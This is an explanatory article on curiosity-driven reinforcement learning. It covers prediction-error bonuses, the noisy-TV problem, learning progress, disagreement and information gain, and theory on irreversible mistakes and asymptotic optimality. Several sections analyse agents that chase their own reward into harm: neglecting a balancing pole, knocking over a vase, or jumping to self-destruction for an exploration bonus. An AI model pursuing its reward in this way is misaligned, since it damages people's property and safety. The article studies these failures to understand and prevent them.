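# Why agents that seek out their own prediction errors can end up in useless or dangerous situations

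## What it means for an agent to seek its own prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game or picking up an object. Some also reward the program for reaching situations whose outcome it predicted badly. They reason that a bad prediction marks a gap in what the program has learned, and that going to such situations will help close it. An error-seeking agent is a program that receives some or all of its reward for choices that lead to large errors in its own predictions. The more common term in the literature is curiosity. This approach can fail because experience cannot remove every large error, and because some large errors occur where a mistake does damage.

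### Agents, rewards and the exploration problem

Take a robot vacuum cleaner that has to find its charging dock in a flat it has never mapped. The robot is the agent. Its state is its situation at a given moment: where it stands, which way it faces, how full its battery is. At each step it takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the flat responds with a new state and a number, the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. The rule by which the robot picks an action in each state is its policy, and learning means adjusting the policy so that the sum of future rewards grows. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write this sum, for a task without an end, as

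G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

Until the robot has touched the dock once, every route gets zero reward, so the reward gives no way to tell a good turn from a bad one. The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. This works well enough in one small room but soon fails in larger environments. Amin and colleagues report that the time a purely random walk takes grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, call the hope of reaching a goal by chance "likely to be futile for all but the simplest of environments". One of their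 test maps, built on the video game Doom, has nine rooms and a single reward for finding a vest. Even an optimal player starting in the farthest room needs about 350 steps to reach it.

Amin and colleagues note that random action can also lead real robots to choose unsafe actions repeatedly. An exploring agent can therefore do harm without seeking out its own prediction errors, so harm during learning is not by itself evidence against error-seeking.

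### The error as a reward

Beside its policy, an error-seeking agent has a world model, the part that predicts what will follow from a given state and action. Google DeepMind's *Is curiosity all you need* describes the usual arrangement: the world model learns alongside the policy and, whenever the agent acts, predicts its next observation. The agent then measures how far off the prediction was:

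e = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. If the robot nudges a door, the model predicts that the door will stay shut and it swings open, e is large. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard reading of the number: a small error shows that the agent has understood this state and action, and a large one that it needs more knowledge there. The agent's total reward becomes

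r = task reward + β · e

where β sets the weight of the error against the task. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the general form of this sum, in which the second term is any intrinsic reward, that is, any reward the agent computes for itself.

Implementations differ in how they scale the error and in what the model predicts. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) divides the error by the largest one so far and then by a number that grows with time, so the bonus shrinks even where the model learns nothing. Many systems also compare compressed encodings of the state rather than raw camera images. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the reason with leaves in a breeze. A model that has to predict every pixel will keep making errors about the leaves, even though their motion is irrelevant to the agent. Their encoding comes from a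 network that looks at two successive states and infers which action the agent took in between. Information about the leaves doesn't help with that inference, so training doesn't push the network to encode it. The size of the error therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses as the prediction target.

The word "curiosity" can mislead here, because the formula above always gives a larger reward for a larger error, and human curiosity may not work that way. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, recount the psychologist Berlyne's hypothesis that human curiosity follows an inverted U, strongest for moderately intense stimuli and weaker for very faint or very strong ones.

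Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea of rewarding an agent for its prediction errors in a 1990 technical report and a 1991 conference paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes two neural networks with opposing objectives. A controller picks actions that maximise the world model's error, while the world model adjusts itself to minimise the same error. As the model learns a situation, its error and the controller's reward both fall there, and the controller moves on to something else, which is the "boredom" in the 1991 title.

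*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses the fading of the bonus to answer the worry that it might distract the agent from its task. The agent receives the bonus for a discovery only while the discovery is new, but it can keep receiving the task reward. In an environment that the model can learn completely, the bonus becomes negligible compared with the task reward in the long run.

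The argument holds only to the extent that the errors fall. Suppose the vacuum robot uses γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and the dock, 50 steps away, gives a reward of 1 once. The discounted value of that reward is about 0.61. If the error at the robot's present spot never drops below 0.02 per step, staying there indefinitely is worth at least 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. A robot that maximises its return therefore stays put, and learning the policy better makes it do so more reliably.

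### Where prediction errors come from

Whether an error will fall depends on its source. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four.

- Too little data: the model has seen few similar examples. The robot has never been in the bedroom.
- Randomness: the outcome is a matter of chance, as with a coin toss or white noise on a television screen.
- A model that lacks information or capacity: the robot cannot see who is standing behind the door, or its network is too small to represent what happens.
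- Imperfect training: the network could represent a good prediction, but the optimisation process fails to find it.

Prediction error is a useful guide to where the agent should go only when it comes from too little data. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and the error is reducible because more data would remove it. Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and the error it causes is irreducible because the outcome is random however much data the agent gathers.

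The remaining two sources don't fit this division well. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) imagine a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Nothing about the keys is inherently random, but predicting how each one will move is extremely difficult. A larger network or a sharper camera might make it possible. Without either, an agent may keep handling the keys and leave its error roughly unchanged, in which case the reward from the keys is as steady as the reward from a coin. Within a year of the original idea, Schmidhuber (1991) wrote in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in environments with randomness the controller will focus on what is inherently unpredictable, and he treated relations that are merely hard to learn as a related difficulty. Later authors named the attraction to random observations the noisy-TV problem.

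One solution is to change what the model predicts. Instead of predicting the next state, Burda and colleagues train a model to predict the output of a second network, with fixed random weights, on the agent's current observation. This output is a fixed function of the input that a predictor of suitable size can represent, so the design removes randomness and lack of capacity from the prediction problem. However, the error now measures how unfamiliar an observation is to the predictor and no longer concerns the consequences of an action.

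### Signals meant to isolate reducible error

Other designs keep the world model and replace the raw error with a quantity that should be large only where more data would help. The difference is clear with two toys from the opening of *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), one that lights up whenever a child presses a button and one that flickers at random. Suppose an agent has both toys, and its model predicts a number between 0 (dark) and 1 (lit), starting at 0.5. On the first press, the error is 0.5 for either toy. After some practice, the model predicts 1 for the button toy, and the error is close to zero. If the other toy is lit half the time, 0.5 remains a good prediction and the error stays at 0.5 forever. An agent rewarded for error therefore ends up with the flickering toy.

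Learning progress is the fall in prediction error that new experience brings:

learning progress = error of the model before the update − error of the model after it

The button toy gives reward only while the model is learning, and the flickering toy gives roughly none from the start. Schmidhuber proposed this reward in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and tested it in an artificial two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions followed a rule and others were random. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The experiment made no other comparison, so it does not show how much better learning progress works than raw error as a reward.

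This quantity has been hard to measure in large problems. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it, and Burda and colleagues called the existing methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large the previous world model's error would have been. The reward is this predicted error minus the present model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a simplified model with independent Gaussian noise, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and is zero when nothing is gained. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but this bound is weaker than that. It guarantees a large reward when the gain is large, but doesn't rule out a large reward when the gain is small.

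Disagreement is the spread between the predictions of several models that have learned from the same experience. Pathak and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, use five models with different starting weights, each of which learns from its own random resample of the data. With k models f₁ to fₖ and their average prediction f̄, the reward for action a in state s is

disagreement = (1/k) · Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

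The models differ where data are scarce. Where data are plentiful and the outcome is random, they all settle on the same average, 0.5 for the flickering toy, so their disagreement disappears even though each model still errs on every flicker. The formula for disagreement does not include the actual next state, so an agent can compute disagreement before it acts, but it can compute its prediction error only afterward.

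Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the model's beliefs:

information gain = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. If a model gives a light a 5% chance of coming on before an experiment and 90% after, the gain is about 2.4 in natural units. If it gives 50% both times, the gain is zero, whether or not the light came on. Amin and colleagues trace the use of this quantity as a reward for exploring agents to Storck and others in 1995. *VIME* (2016) extended it to neural-network models in continuous control tasks, where beliefs can't be computed exactly and the method has to approximate them. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies the same approximation to a compressed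 representation of the state.

All of these are estimates that take time to become good. After half a dozen flickers, the models' estimates of how often the random toy lights up still differ, and each new flicker still changes them a little. The agent's attraction to the toy weakens only as data accumulate. Hou and colleagues object that most existing methods need either strong prior assumptions or very large amounts of data to filter out noise, and that noise dominates exploration in the meantime.

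### What the error selects, and what can go wrong

The same formula can be used to choose very different kinds of things, including recorded data for a model to study again. Schmidhuber remarked in 1991 that his principle applied to choosing training examples for any learning system. Sun and colleagues survey its use in classification, where a good choice of samples saves training steps and labelling costs. A bad choice wastes computing time, but replaying recorded events does not add to their consequences.

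An agent can also use prediction error to choose situations inside a simulator. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, a video-game player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she gets a "game over", she loses only the time it takes to play back to the same point. They therefore count exploration reward beyond the end of a game, because an agent whose future return drops to zero at that point might become too risk-averse. This is sensible in a game, where the agent can start again, but a vacuum robot that falls down the stairs may not be able to.

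Finally, an agent can use prediction error to choose which real situations to enter. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta ran their method on a physical robot arm, which learned to handle objects from scratch. Of these uses, only this one exposes anyone to harm during exploration, because a high score leads to a physical event that can affect nearby people and objects. A policy trained in a simulator also belongs in this category once someone installs it in a machine that acts in the world and keeps seeking errors there.

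Exploration of this kind can be unhelpful, when the agent learns little, or unsafe, when it does harm, and either failure can easily occur without the other. A vacuum robot that stays in front of a television learns little but harms nobody. A robot that pushes a vase off a shelf may reduce its prediction error and make real learning progress, but it has broken the vase, which is irreversible. Learning progress, disagreement and information gain all address the first kind of failure, but their formulas contain no term for damage. To avoid damage, an agent needs a separate measure of harm, usually called a cost, and a constraint that limits it while the agent is still learning.

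## Theory: why the largest errors lie in hard, random and unstable places

A world model may have to serve for tasks that nobody has specified yet, in different environments. A plan based on the model can fail wherever the model is badly wrong, so it seems sensible to collect data where its predictions are worst. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) prove this argument and present an algorithm based on it in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*. Their proof depends on a definition of error that differs from the raw prediction error most error-seeking agents use.

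### A bound on how badly a later task can go

The agent first collects data without any task reward. Someone then gives it a task, in the form of rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent works out a policy entirely inside its world model. The environment has adjustable settings, such as the roughness of the ground or the number of blocks on the floor. For a given task and setting,

regret = value of the best possible policy − value of the agent's policy

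where both values are discounted sums of reward in the real environment.

Rigter and colleagues measure the model's error by the total variation distance between the next-state probabilities it predicts and the true ones. This distance is the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the model gives a door a 30% chance of opening and the true chance is 50%, the distance is 0.2.

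The proof starts with a single fixed policy and asks how far its value inside the model can lie from its true value. No policy can collect more than 1/(1−γ) in total. An error of size TV at one step can therefore shift the expected future reward by at most 2·TV/(1−γ). Adding up the discounted shifts over all steps contributes a further factor of γ/(1−γ), so

|value in the model − true value| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · average error along the policy's path in the model.

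The agent will use the policy with the highest value in the model, which may not be the best policy in reality. In the model, the chosen policy's value is at least as high as that of the truly best policy. If the chosen policy is worse in reality, the model must underestimate the best policy, overestimate the chosen one, or both. The regret is at most the sum of these two errors, and the inequality above limits each of them.

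The agent knows neither policy while it collects data, because it doesn't yet know the task. So the last step replaces both averages with E, the largest average error that any policy can reach in the model:

regret ≤ 4γ/(1−γ)² · E

This limit holds for every task, and the largest E across all settings gives a limit for the worst environment too. A policy that reaches E by definition seeks out the model's errors, so error-seeking serves to find the quantity that limits later failure.

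The result assumes that the agent can find the exactly optimal policy inside its model. Rigter and colleagues defend this assumption because the model can generate unlimited practice data, though they concede that real training will only approximate that policy. The result also assumes that the model's compressed encoding of past observations keeps all the relevant information, so that all the error lies in the predicted transitions.

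The bound is a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front of E is 360, while regret can never exceed 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so the bound is uninformative once E passes about 0.028. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 39,600 and the limit on E falls to about 0.0025. Because values here are never negative, a sharper inequality would halve the factor, but even the resulting limit of 0.056 at γ = 0.9 is very strict for a model that predicts from camera images. The theorem is more useful as a reason to reduce the largest error than as a guarantee about any particular robot.

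### Testing the idea in simulation

An agent cannot compute E because the true transition probabilities are unknown. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, WAKER, estimates E from the disagreement among ten neural networks. For each episode, WAKER picks a setting of the environment uniformly at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the WAKER-M variant favours settings with high estimated error, and WAKER-R favours settings where the estimate is falling fastest. The agent explores the chosen setting, the model trains on the new data, and WAKER updates its error estimates using runs simulated in the model.

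The tests used simulated robots that walk or hop over generated terrain or push coloured blocks to target areas. After six days of training without task rewards, Rigter and colleagues derived policies for 14 tasks and scored each by the average of its worst 10 runs out of 100. In one block-sorting task, WAKER-M put 71% of the blocks in the right place in those runs, compared with 40% when the settings were chosen uniformly at random. With a simulated car as the robot, the figures were 89% and 67%. WAKER-M beat uniform choice on 13 of the 14 tasks, though only narrowly on some of the walking tasks.

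A comparison method that trained only in the most complex setting did badly, placing 4% of the blocks in the sorting task with the car. Rigter and colleagues expected this, because the bound requires low error in every setting, including the easy ones. How the robot explored within each setting mattered even more than the choice of setting. When it moved at random, sorting without the car reached at most 1% in the worst runs, however the settings were chosen. Rigter and colleagues name this dependence on a good exploration policy as a limitation of their approach.

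WAKER-M also did better overall than WAKER-R, which supports collecting more data where models disagree. The result does not show that agents should chase large errors rather than learning progress, because the experiment did not test an agent rewarded for raw error. Both variants use disagreement, which already discounts randomness, and none of the test environments contained a deliberate source of noise.

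The theorem doesn't support seeking raw error either. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a total variation distance of zero because its probabilities are correct, but its raw error stays at 0.5, as with the randomly flickering toy. An agent that sought high total variation distance, the error used in the theorem, would therefore stop seeking out the coin once it had learned the odds.

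Some error in the theorem's sense can still persist, for example when the network is too small to represent what happens. More data from such a setting does not change E. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how training stalls in a closely related case. A second program chooses the mazes with the highest regret for an agent to train on. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The agent can do no better than guess, which averages 0, so its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9, so their regret can never exceed 0.9, and the program keeps choosing the two T-mazes although the agent could still improve on all the others. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour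 in the T-mazes and then repeating the search among the remaining mazes.

The bound also has no term for what happens while the agent collects its data, because regret compares finished policies on later tasks. If the robot breaks a shelf of glassware while learning an accurate model, the regret is the same as if it had broken nothing.

### What a large error is made of

The coin is a special case of a general identity. Suppose many copies of a model each train on a different random sample of data, and all predict the same outcome. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, use a standard result that splits their expected squared error into a sum:

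expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is how much the outcome varies around its own average, and it doesn't depend on the model or the data. Bias is the gap between the copies' average prediction and the outcome's true average. Variance is how much the copies' predictions differ from one another, and disagreement among a few networks is an estimate of it.

These terms correspond roughly to the causes of error described earlier. Noise comes from chance and from information missing from the model's inputs, bias comes from a network that is too small, and variance comes from too little data. Variance is the part that more experience reliably removes. The correspondence is looser for predictions that are not numbers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) restricts the exact sum to squared error and notes that classification has similar ideas but no single formula.

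An agent rewarded for its total error goes where that total is largest, whichever term makes it large. This can work well early in training, when almost everything is unfamiliar and variance dominates. As data accumulate, variance shrinks everywhere, but noise and the bias of a model that is too simple remain. The ranking of places by error then approaches a ranking by noise and bias alone. Raw error is therefore least useful late in learning, when the agent has mastered the easy places and most needs help finding what is left to learn.

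Cohn and colleagues reduce the variance directly by estimating how much each possible new observation would lower it across all the inputs the model will face, then picking the one that would lower it most. Unlike seeking out the largest current error, this method ignores noise and counts what an observation reveals about other places. It assumes that bias is negligible. Cohn and colleagues also list simpler rules in use at the time, including choosing places "where we perform poorly", which is a direct form of error-seeking.

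An invented example with three places shows how much the rules differ. A corridor is easy to learn, and its expected squared error after n visits is 1/n. A workshop full of tools is harder, and its error is 4/n. A screen shows random values with a variance of 1. The model can do no better there than predict the average of the values it has seen, which gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n.

| Place | Expected error | After 10 visits | Part that is noise | Fall in error from the 11th visit |
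|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1/n | 0.10 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Workshop | 4/n | 0.40 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Random screen | 1 + 1/n | 1.10 | 1 | 0.009 |

An agent that seeks the largest raw error goes to the screen, which has the highest value in the middle column, 1.10. An agent that seeks learning progress goes to the workshop, where the next visit lowers the error four times as much as anywhere else. Without the screen, both agents would go to the workshop. Seeking error can be sensible because, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes, prediction error is higher where the agent has spent less time and where the dynamics are complex.

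The gap widens over time. After one visit to each place, an agent that always goes where its expected error is largest makes three more visits to the workshop, which bring the error there down to 1. From then on it visits only the screen, where the error never falls to 1. After 1,000 visits in total, it has been to the corridor once, the workshop four times and the screen 995 times. An agent guided by the expected fall in error instead makes about 500 visits to the workshop and 250 to each of the other places. It still goes to the screen because it has to learn the average there.

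Excluding the screen's noise, the agent that seeks raw error is left with a total error of about 2.0 across the three places, the agent that seeks learning progress with 0.016, and an agent that takes the places in turn with 0.018. In this example, seeking learning progress is barely better than having no preference, while seeking raw error leaves over a hundred times as much to learn. A good preference would matter more with more places or greater differences between them.

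In the example the agent knows the expected fall in error exactly. A real agent has to measure it, which is difficult. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) measures learning progress by how much an update raises the log probability of a single observation, and gives pure noise a reward of zero. That reward is correct only once the model's predictions have stopped changing. On the eleventh visit to the screen, the model shifts its prediction slightly towards the value it has just seen. This lowers its squared error on that value from 1.10 to 0.91 on average, a fall of 0.19, but lowers its expected error on the next value by only 0.009, so most of the apparent progress comes from fitting a single random value.

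Calculating this measure also requires scoring the updated model on an observation it has already seen. The same paper shows that the prediction errors of an in-context learner, a model that learns from examples in its input without changing its weights, are therefore not enough to calculate it in general. Hou and colleagues use their second network because of another version of this problem. They prove that if the agent compares its present error with that of a single earlier model, the difference can be negative even when the observation was informative.

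An agent can also learn for some time without its error falling. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a reward based on the change in error would then indicate no learning, or even unlearning if the error rose for a while. It therefore treats falling error as a proxy for learning progress rather than a definition of it. An agent rewarded for reducing its error may leave a difficult but learnable place too early, which is the opposite mistake to staying at the screen.

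### Small differences that grow

Prediction errors can be large even when nothing is random and the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step and the model has learned this rule perfectly, but the agent's measurement of the starting value is off by 0.01. Its prediction is then off by 0.02 one step ahead and by 1.28 seven steps ahead. More practice doesn't help, because the model already has the right rule. A sensor ten times as precise helps only a little, since the error passes 1 after ten steps instead of seven. If the quantity halved at every step, the initial error would shrink to almost nothing.

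Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured this effect in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They trained neural networks to predict a simulated system with three state variables, in which disturbances die out when the size of a parameter ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Each network made long-range forecasts by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs. For stable systems, the forecast error soon levelled off, and it made little difference whether the system was moderately or very stable. As ρ approached 1, the forecasts quickly became worse. Above 1, the errors grew too fast to compute or plot sensibly. Of the factors the study varied, which included noise, the amount of data and the design of the network, the system's own dynamics affected the error most.

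Lambert and colleagues studied only prediction and did not reward any agent for error. Whether an agent rewarded for error would be drawn to unstable systems depends on how it computes its reward. Many agents compare each prediction with the next observation. For these agents, the initial mismatch of 0.01 leads to an error of 0.02 in the doubling example and 0.005 where the quantity halves, so the unstable system is only slightly more rewarding. The difference becomes large when the agent predicts many steps ahead or when a long time passes between observations.

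Using disagreement between models doesn't automatically solve this problem. In the doubling system, if two models' predictions start 0.01 apart and each model continues from its own forecast, the predictions are 1.28 apart seven steps later. An agent can take this gap as a sign that it has much left to learn, even though the models are nearly identical. Comparing their one-step predictions from the same state avoids this growth.

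Instability matters more when the agent's own actions hold it in check. An unstable environment becomes disordered or harmful unless the agent acts to prevent it. For example, a robot that keeps a pole upright sees roughly the same thing at every step and soon predicts it well. If it stops correcting, a tiny initial tilt determines which way the pole falls and what it hits. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can therefore get more reward by neglecting the pole than by balancing it. How long this lasts depends on whether the agent can learn to predict the fall. The fall of a heavy pole in an empty room soon becomes predictable, but a fall among glassware may not.

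### When a fatal action pays

Prediction errors are also large in dangerous states, because an agent that survives spends most of its time in safe ones. Its model has few examples of falls, collisions and fires, so it predicts them badly. Burda and colleagues, in their paper on random network distillation, suggest that this rarity may explain the risky play they observed in a game-playing agent.

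Any reward for unfamiliarity, not only prediction error, makes rare hazards attractive, even if the agent has no world model. An older kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, for example 1/√n after n visits. A ledge visited once then gives a bonus of 1, while a floor visited 100 times gives 0.1.

Whether the attraction is strong enough for the agent to accept its own destruction depends on what it expects afterwards. Consider one more invented example with γ = 0.99. Staying in a safe area brings a bonus of 0.1 per step, which is worth 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10 in total. A jump off a ledge brings a single bonus b and kills the agent. The jump pays if

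b + γ · (value of what follows death) > 10

With b = 2, everything depends on the second term.

| What follows death | Worth of the jump | Smallest bonus at which a jump pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more counts | 2 | more than 10 |
| A restart worth 5 | 2 + 0.99 · 5 = 6.95 | more than 5.05 |
| A restart worth 10 | 2 + 0.99 · 10 = 11.9 | more than 0.1 |

The designer chooses between these rows when deciding how the agent should count rewards past the end of an episode. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that an episode had ended, so that death was "just another transition to the agent". They removed it because it can reveal the task. A reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, a game in which the player loses by missing a ball, and a negative reward per step would make an agent end the game as fast as possible. An agent trained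 with the signal might therefore play well just to keep collecting its bonus. They found that even without the signal, their agents avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This resembles the second row of the table, where the restart is worth less than staying alive.

Burda and colleagues warn in the random network distillation paper that if task rewards also continue past the end of a game, an agent can collect a reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this forever. They therefore stop counting task rewards at "game over" and let only the exploration bonus continue.

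The condition also covers harm that doesn't kill the agent. A vacuum robot that knocks over a vase loses none of its future bonuses, as in the last row of the table, so knocking it over increases the robot's total reward whenever the bonus for doing so exceeds that of an ordinary step. Treating death as the end of all reward can make an agent protect itself, but gives it no reason to protect anything else.

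Jumping becomes less attractive with repetition if the agent can learn what happens. Suppose the bonus for the k-th jump is 2/k, a restart is worth 10, and an ordinary step brings 0.1. The first 19 jumps are then better than an ordinary step, and the twentieth is equally good. In a game, the agent loses some time replaying. In a world with irreversible states, it may be unable to restart after the first jump.

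But the safe area also becomes familiar, which makes jumping more attractive. If the safe area's bonus drops from 0.1 to 0.01 per step, the value of staying there falls from 10 to 1. A first jump with a bonus of 2 is then worth more than staying, even to an agent that counts nothing after its death. How dangerous an error-seeking agent becomes therefore depends partly on how much it can still learn in the safe area.

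Repetition doesn't make a random outcome predictable. The screen in the earlier example gives a bonus of at least 1 at every step however often the agent watches it, so watching it forever is worth more than 100. Suppose the jump is also random, so that the agent can never predict how it will land, and the bonus is 0.5 + 1.5/k. The bonus then stays above 0.5, and with a restart worth 10, every further jump is worth taking. An agent's attraction to a learnable hazard ends after enough accidents, but its attraction to a hazard with unpredictable consequences can continue for as long as the agent runs.

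## Theory: exploring a world with irreversible mistakes

In the ledge example, the value of jumping depended on whether the agent could start again afterwards. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that it can. This work deals with ergodic environments, in which an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. A robot vacuum on a single floor is in a roughly ergodic environment, because it can drive from any spot to any other. Adding a staircase makes the environment non-ergodic, because the robot can fall down the stairs but can't climb them.

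### What ergodicity assumes away

Regret here is the reward an agent misses, including while it learns, compared with following a good policy from the start. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step goes to zero over time. In an ergodic environment, an agent can achieve this by trying every action often enough. Suppose the robot loses at most 50 units of reward before it recovers from each mistake. A thousand mistakes in a million steps then add up to an average loss of at most 0.05 per step, which falls further as mistakes become rarer. But if the robot falls down the stairs at step 10, it loses its reward at every later step, so the average loss never goes to zero. Returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals removes this problem, as ergodicity does.

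Without some such assumption, no agent can guarantee a good result. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which before it acts. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such traps rule out sublinear regret even when the number of possible environments is finite. Kosoy adds that most methods with proven performance guarantees therefore assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

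Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare the assumption of ergodicity with another common simplification, that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when real noise has a different shape, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it doesn't account for catastrophe.

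### A more lenient standard

Since traps put low regret out of reach, Cohen and colleagues study a weaker promise, asymptotic optimality. It concerns the value of the agent's policy from its present position onwards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant discount factor,

value = (1 − γ) · expected discounted sum of future rewards

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means maximum reward forever. At each step, the agent falls short by

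gap = best value possible from the present position − value of the agent's policy from there

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Both definitions require this in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate as precisely as desired. These environments include worlds whose rules change over time and worlds that never return to the same state.

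If an agent chooses between two levers that pay out with probability 2/3 and 1/3, strong optimality requires its chance of pulling the worse lever to shrink to zero. Weak optimality only requires the share of pulls spent on the worse lever to shrink to zero, so the agent may still return to that lever for long stretches if these become rare.

The words "from the present position" make the standard very lenient. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent that destroys itself on its first step, and gets a reward of 0 whatever it does next, counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from where it is. The definition therefore permits an agent to destroy itself, and the 2020 paper proves that, under one further assumption, it comes close to requiring this.

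### Why the agent must try everything

The further assumption, "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The environment may give the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

Suppose the vacuum robot passes a switch on the wall infinitely many times but presses it only three times. A second environment could be identical to the real one except that a fourth press brings maximum reward forever. The robot never makes the fourth press, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, the best policy at the switch has a value of 1, but the robot's value stays below 1 by some margin because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which is computable if the first one is. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must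 therefore press the switch a fourth time. The same argument applies to the fifth press and every later one.

Under Cohen and colleagues' general result, the "Try Everything" lemma, a strongly optimal agent tries each computable way of behaving infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The same holds for a weakly optimal agent if the situation also recurs with a positive long-run frequency. In the paper, one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have to jump. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for good.

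The theorem then needs a definition of opportunity. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a particular policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with a probability of at least ε, a fixed number above zero. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible: from some point on, the agent has no recognisable way to give it even a small fixed chance. By the lemma, the agent takes such opportunities infinitely often. The probability that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

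(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this probability is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000, and it approaches zero as attempts continue. This leads to the theorem that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without a heaven, with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it become too rare to have a positive frequency.

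If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They defend the term by noting that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent without any such means would have lost a great deal of ability. They concede that the term doesn't suit a chess program. It doesn't suit a vacuum robot either, since a gate at the top of the stairs stops the robot from falling but leaves it free to clean. The theorem doesn't distinguish between destruction and the loss of the ability to self-destruct, although the owner may want the gate.

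The proof relies only on destruction being an event, so it also applies to harm to somebody else, such as flooding the flat below, and to welcome events, such as finding the dock.

### Seeking information rather than error

Among the agents with a proof of asymptotic optimality are BayesExp, which has the weak form, and Inq, which has the strong form if its discounting is geometric or similar. Both explore in order to gain information. They keep a list of candidate environments with a probability for each, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. The 2019 paper on Inq uses an identity for what such an agent expects to learn from a course of action:

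expected information gain = Σ (probability of candidate) · KL(candidate's predictions ‖ average prediction)

The average weights each candidate by its probability. Like disagreement between models, this quantity falls to zero for the flickering toy once all the candidates give the same odds.

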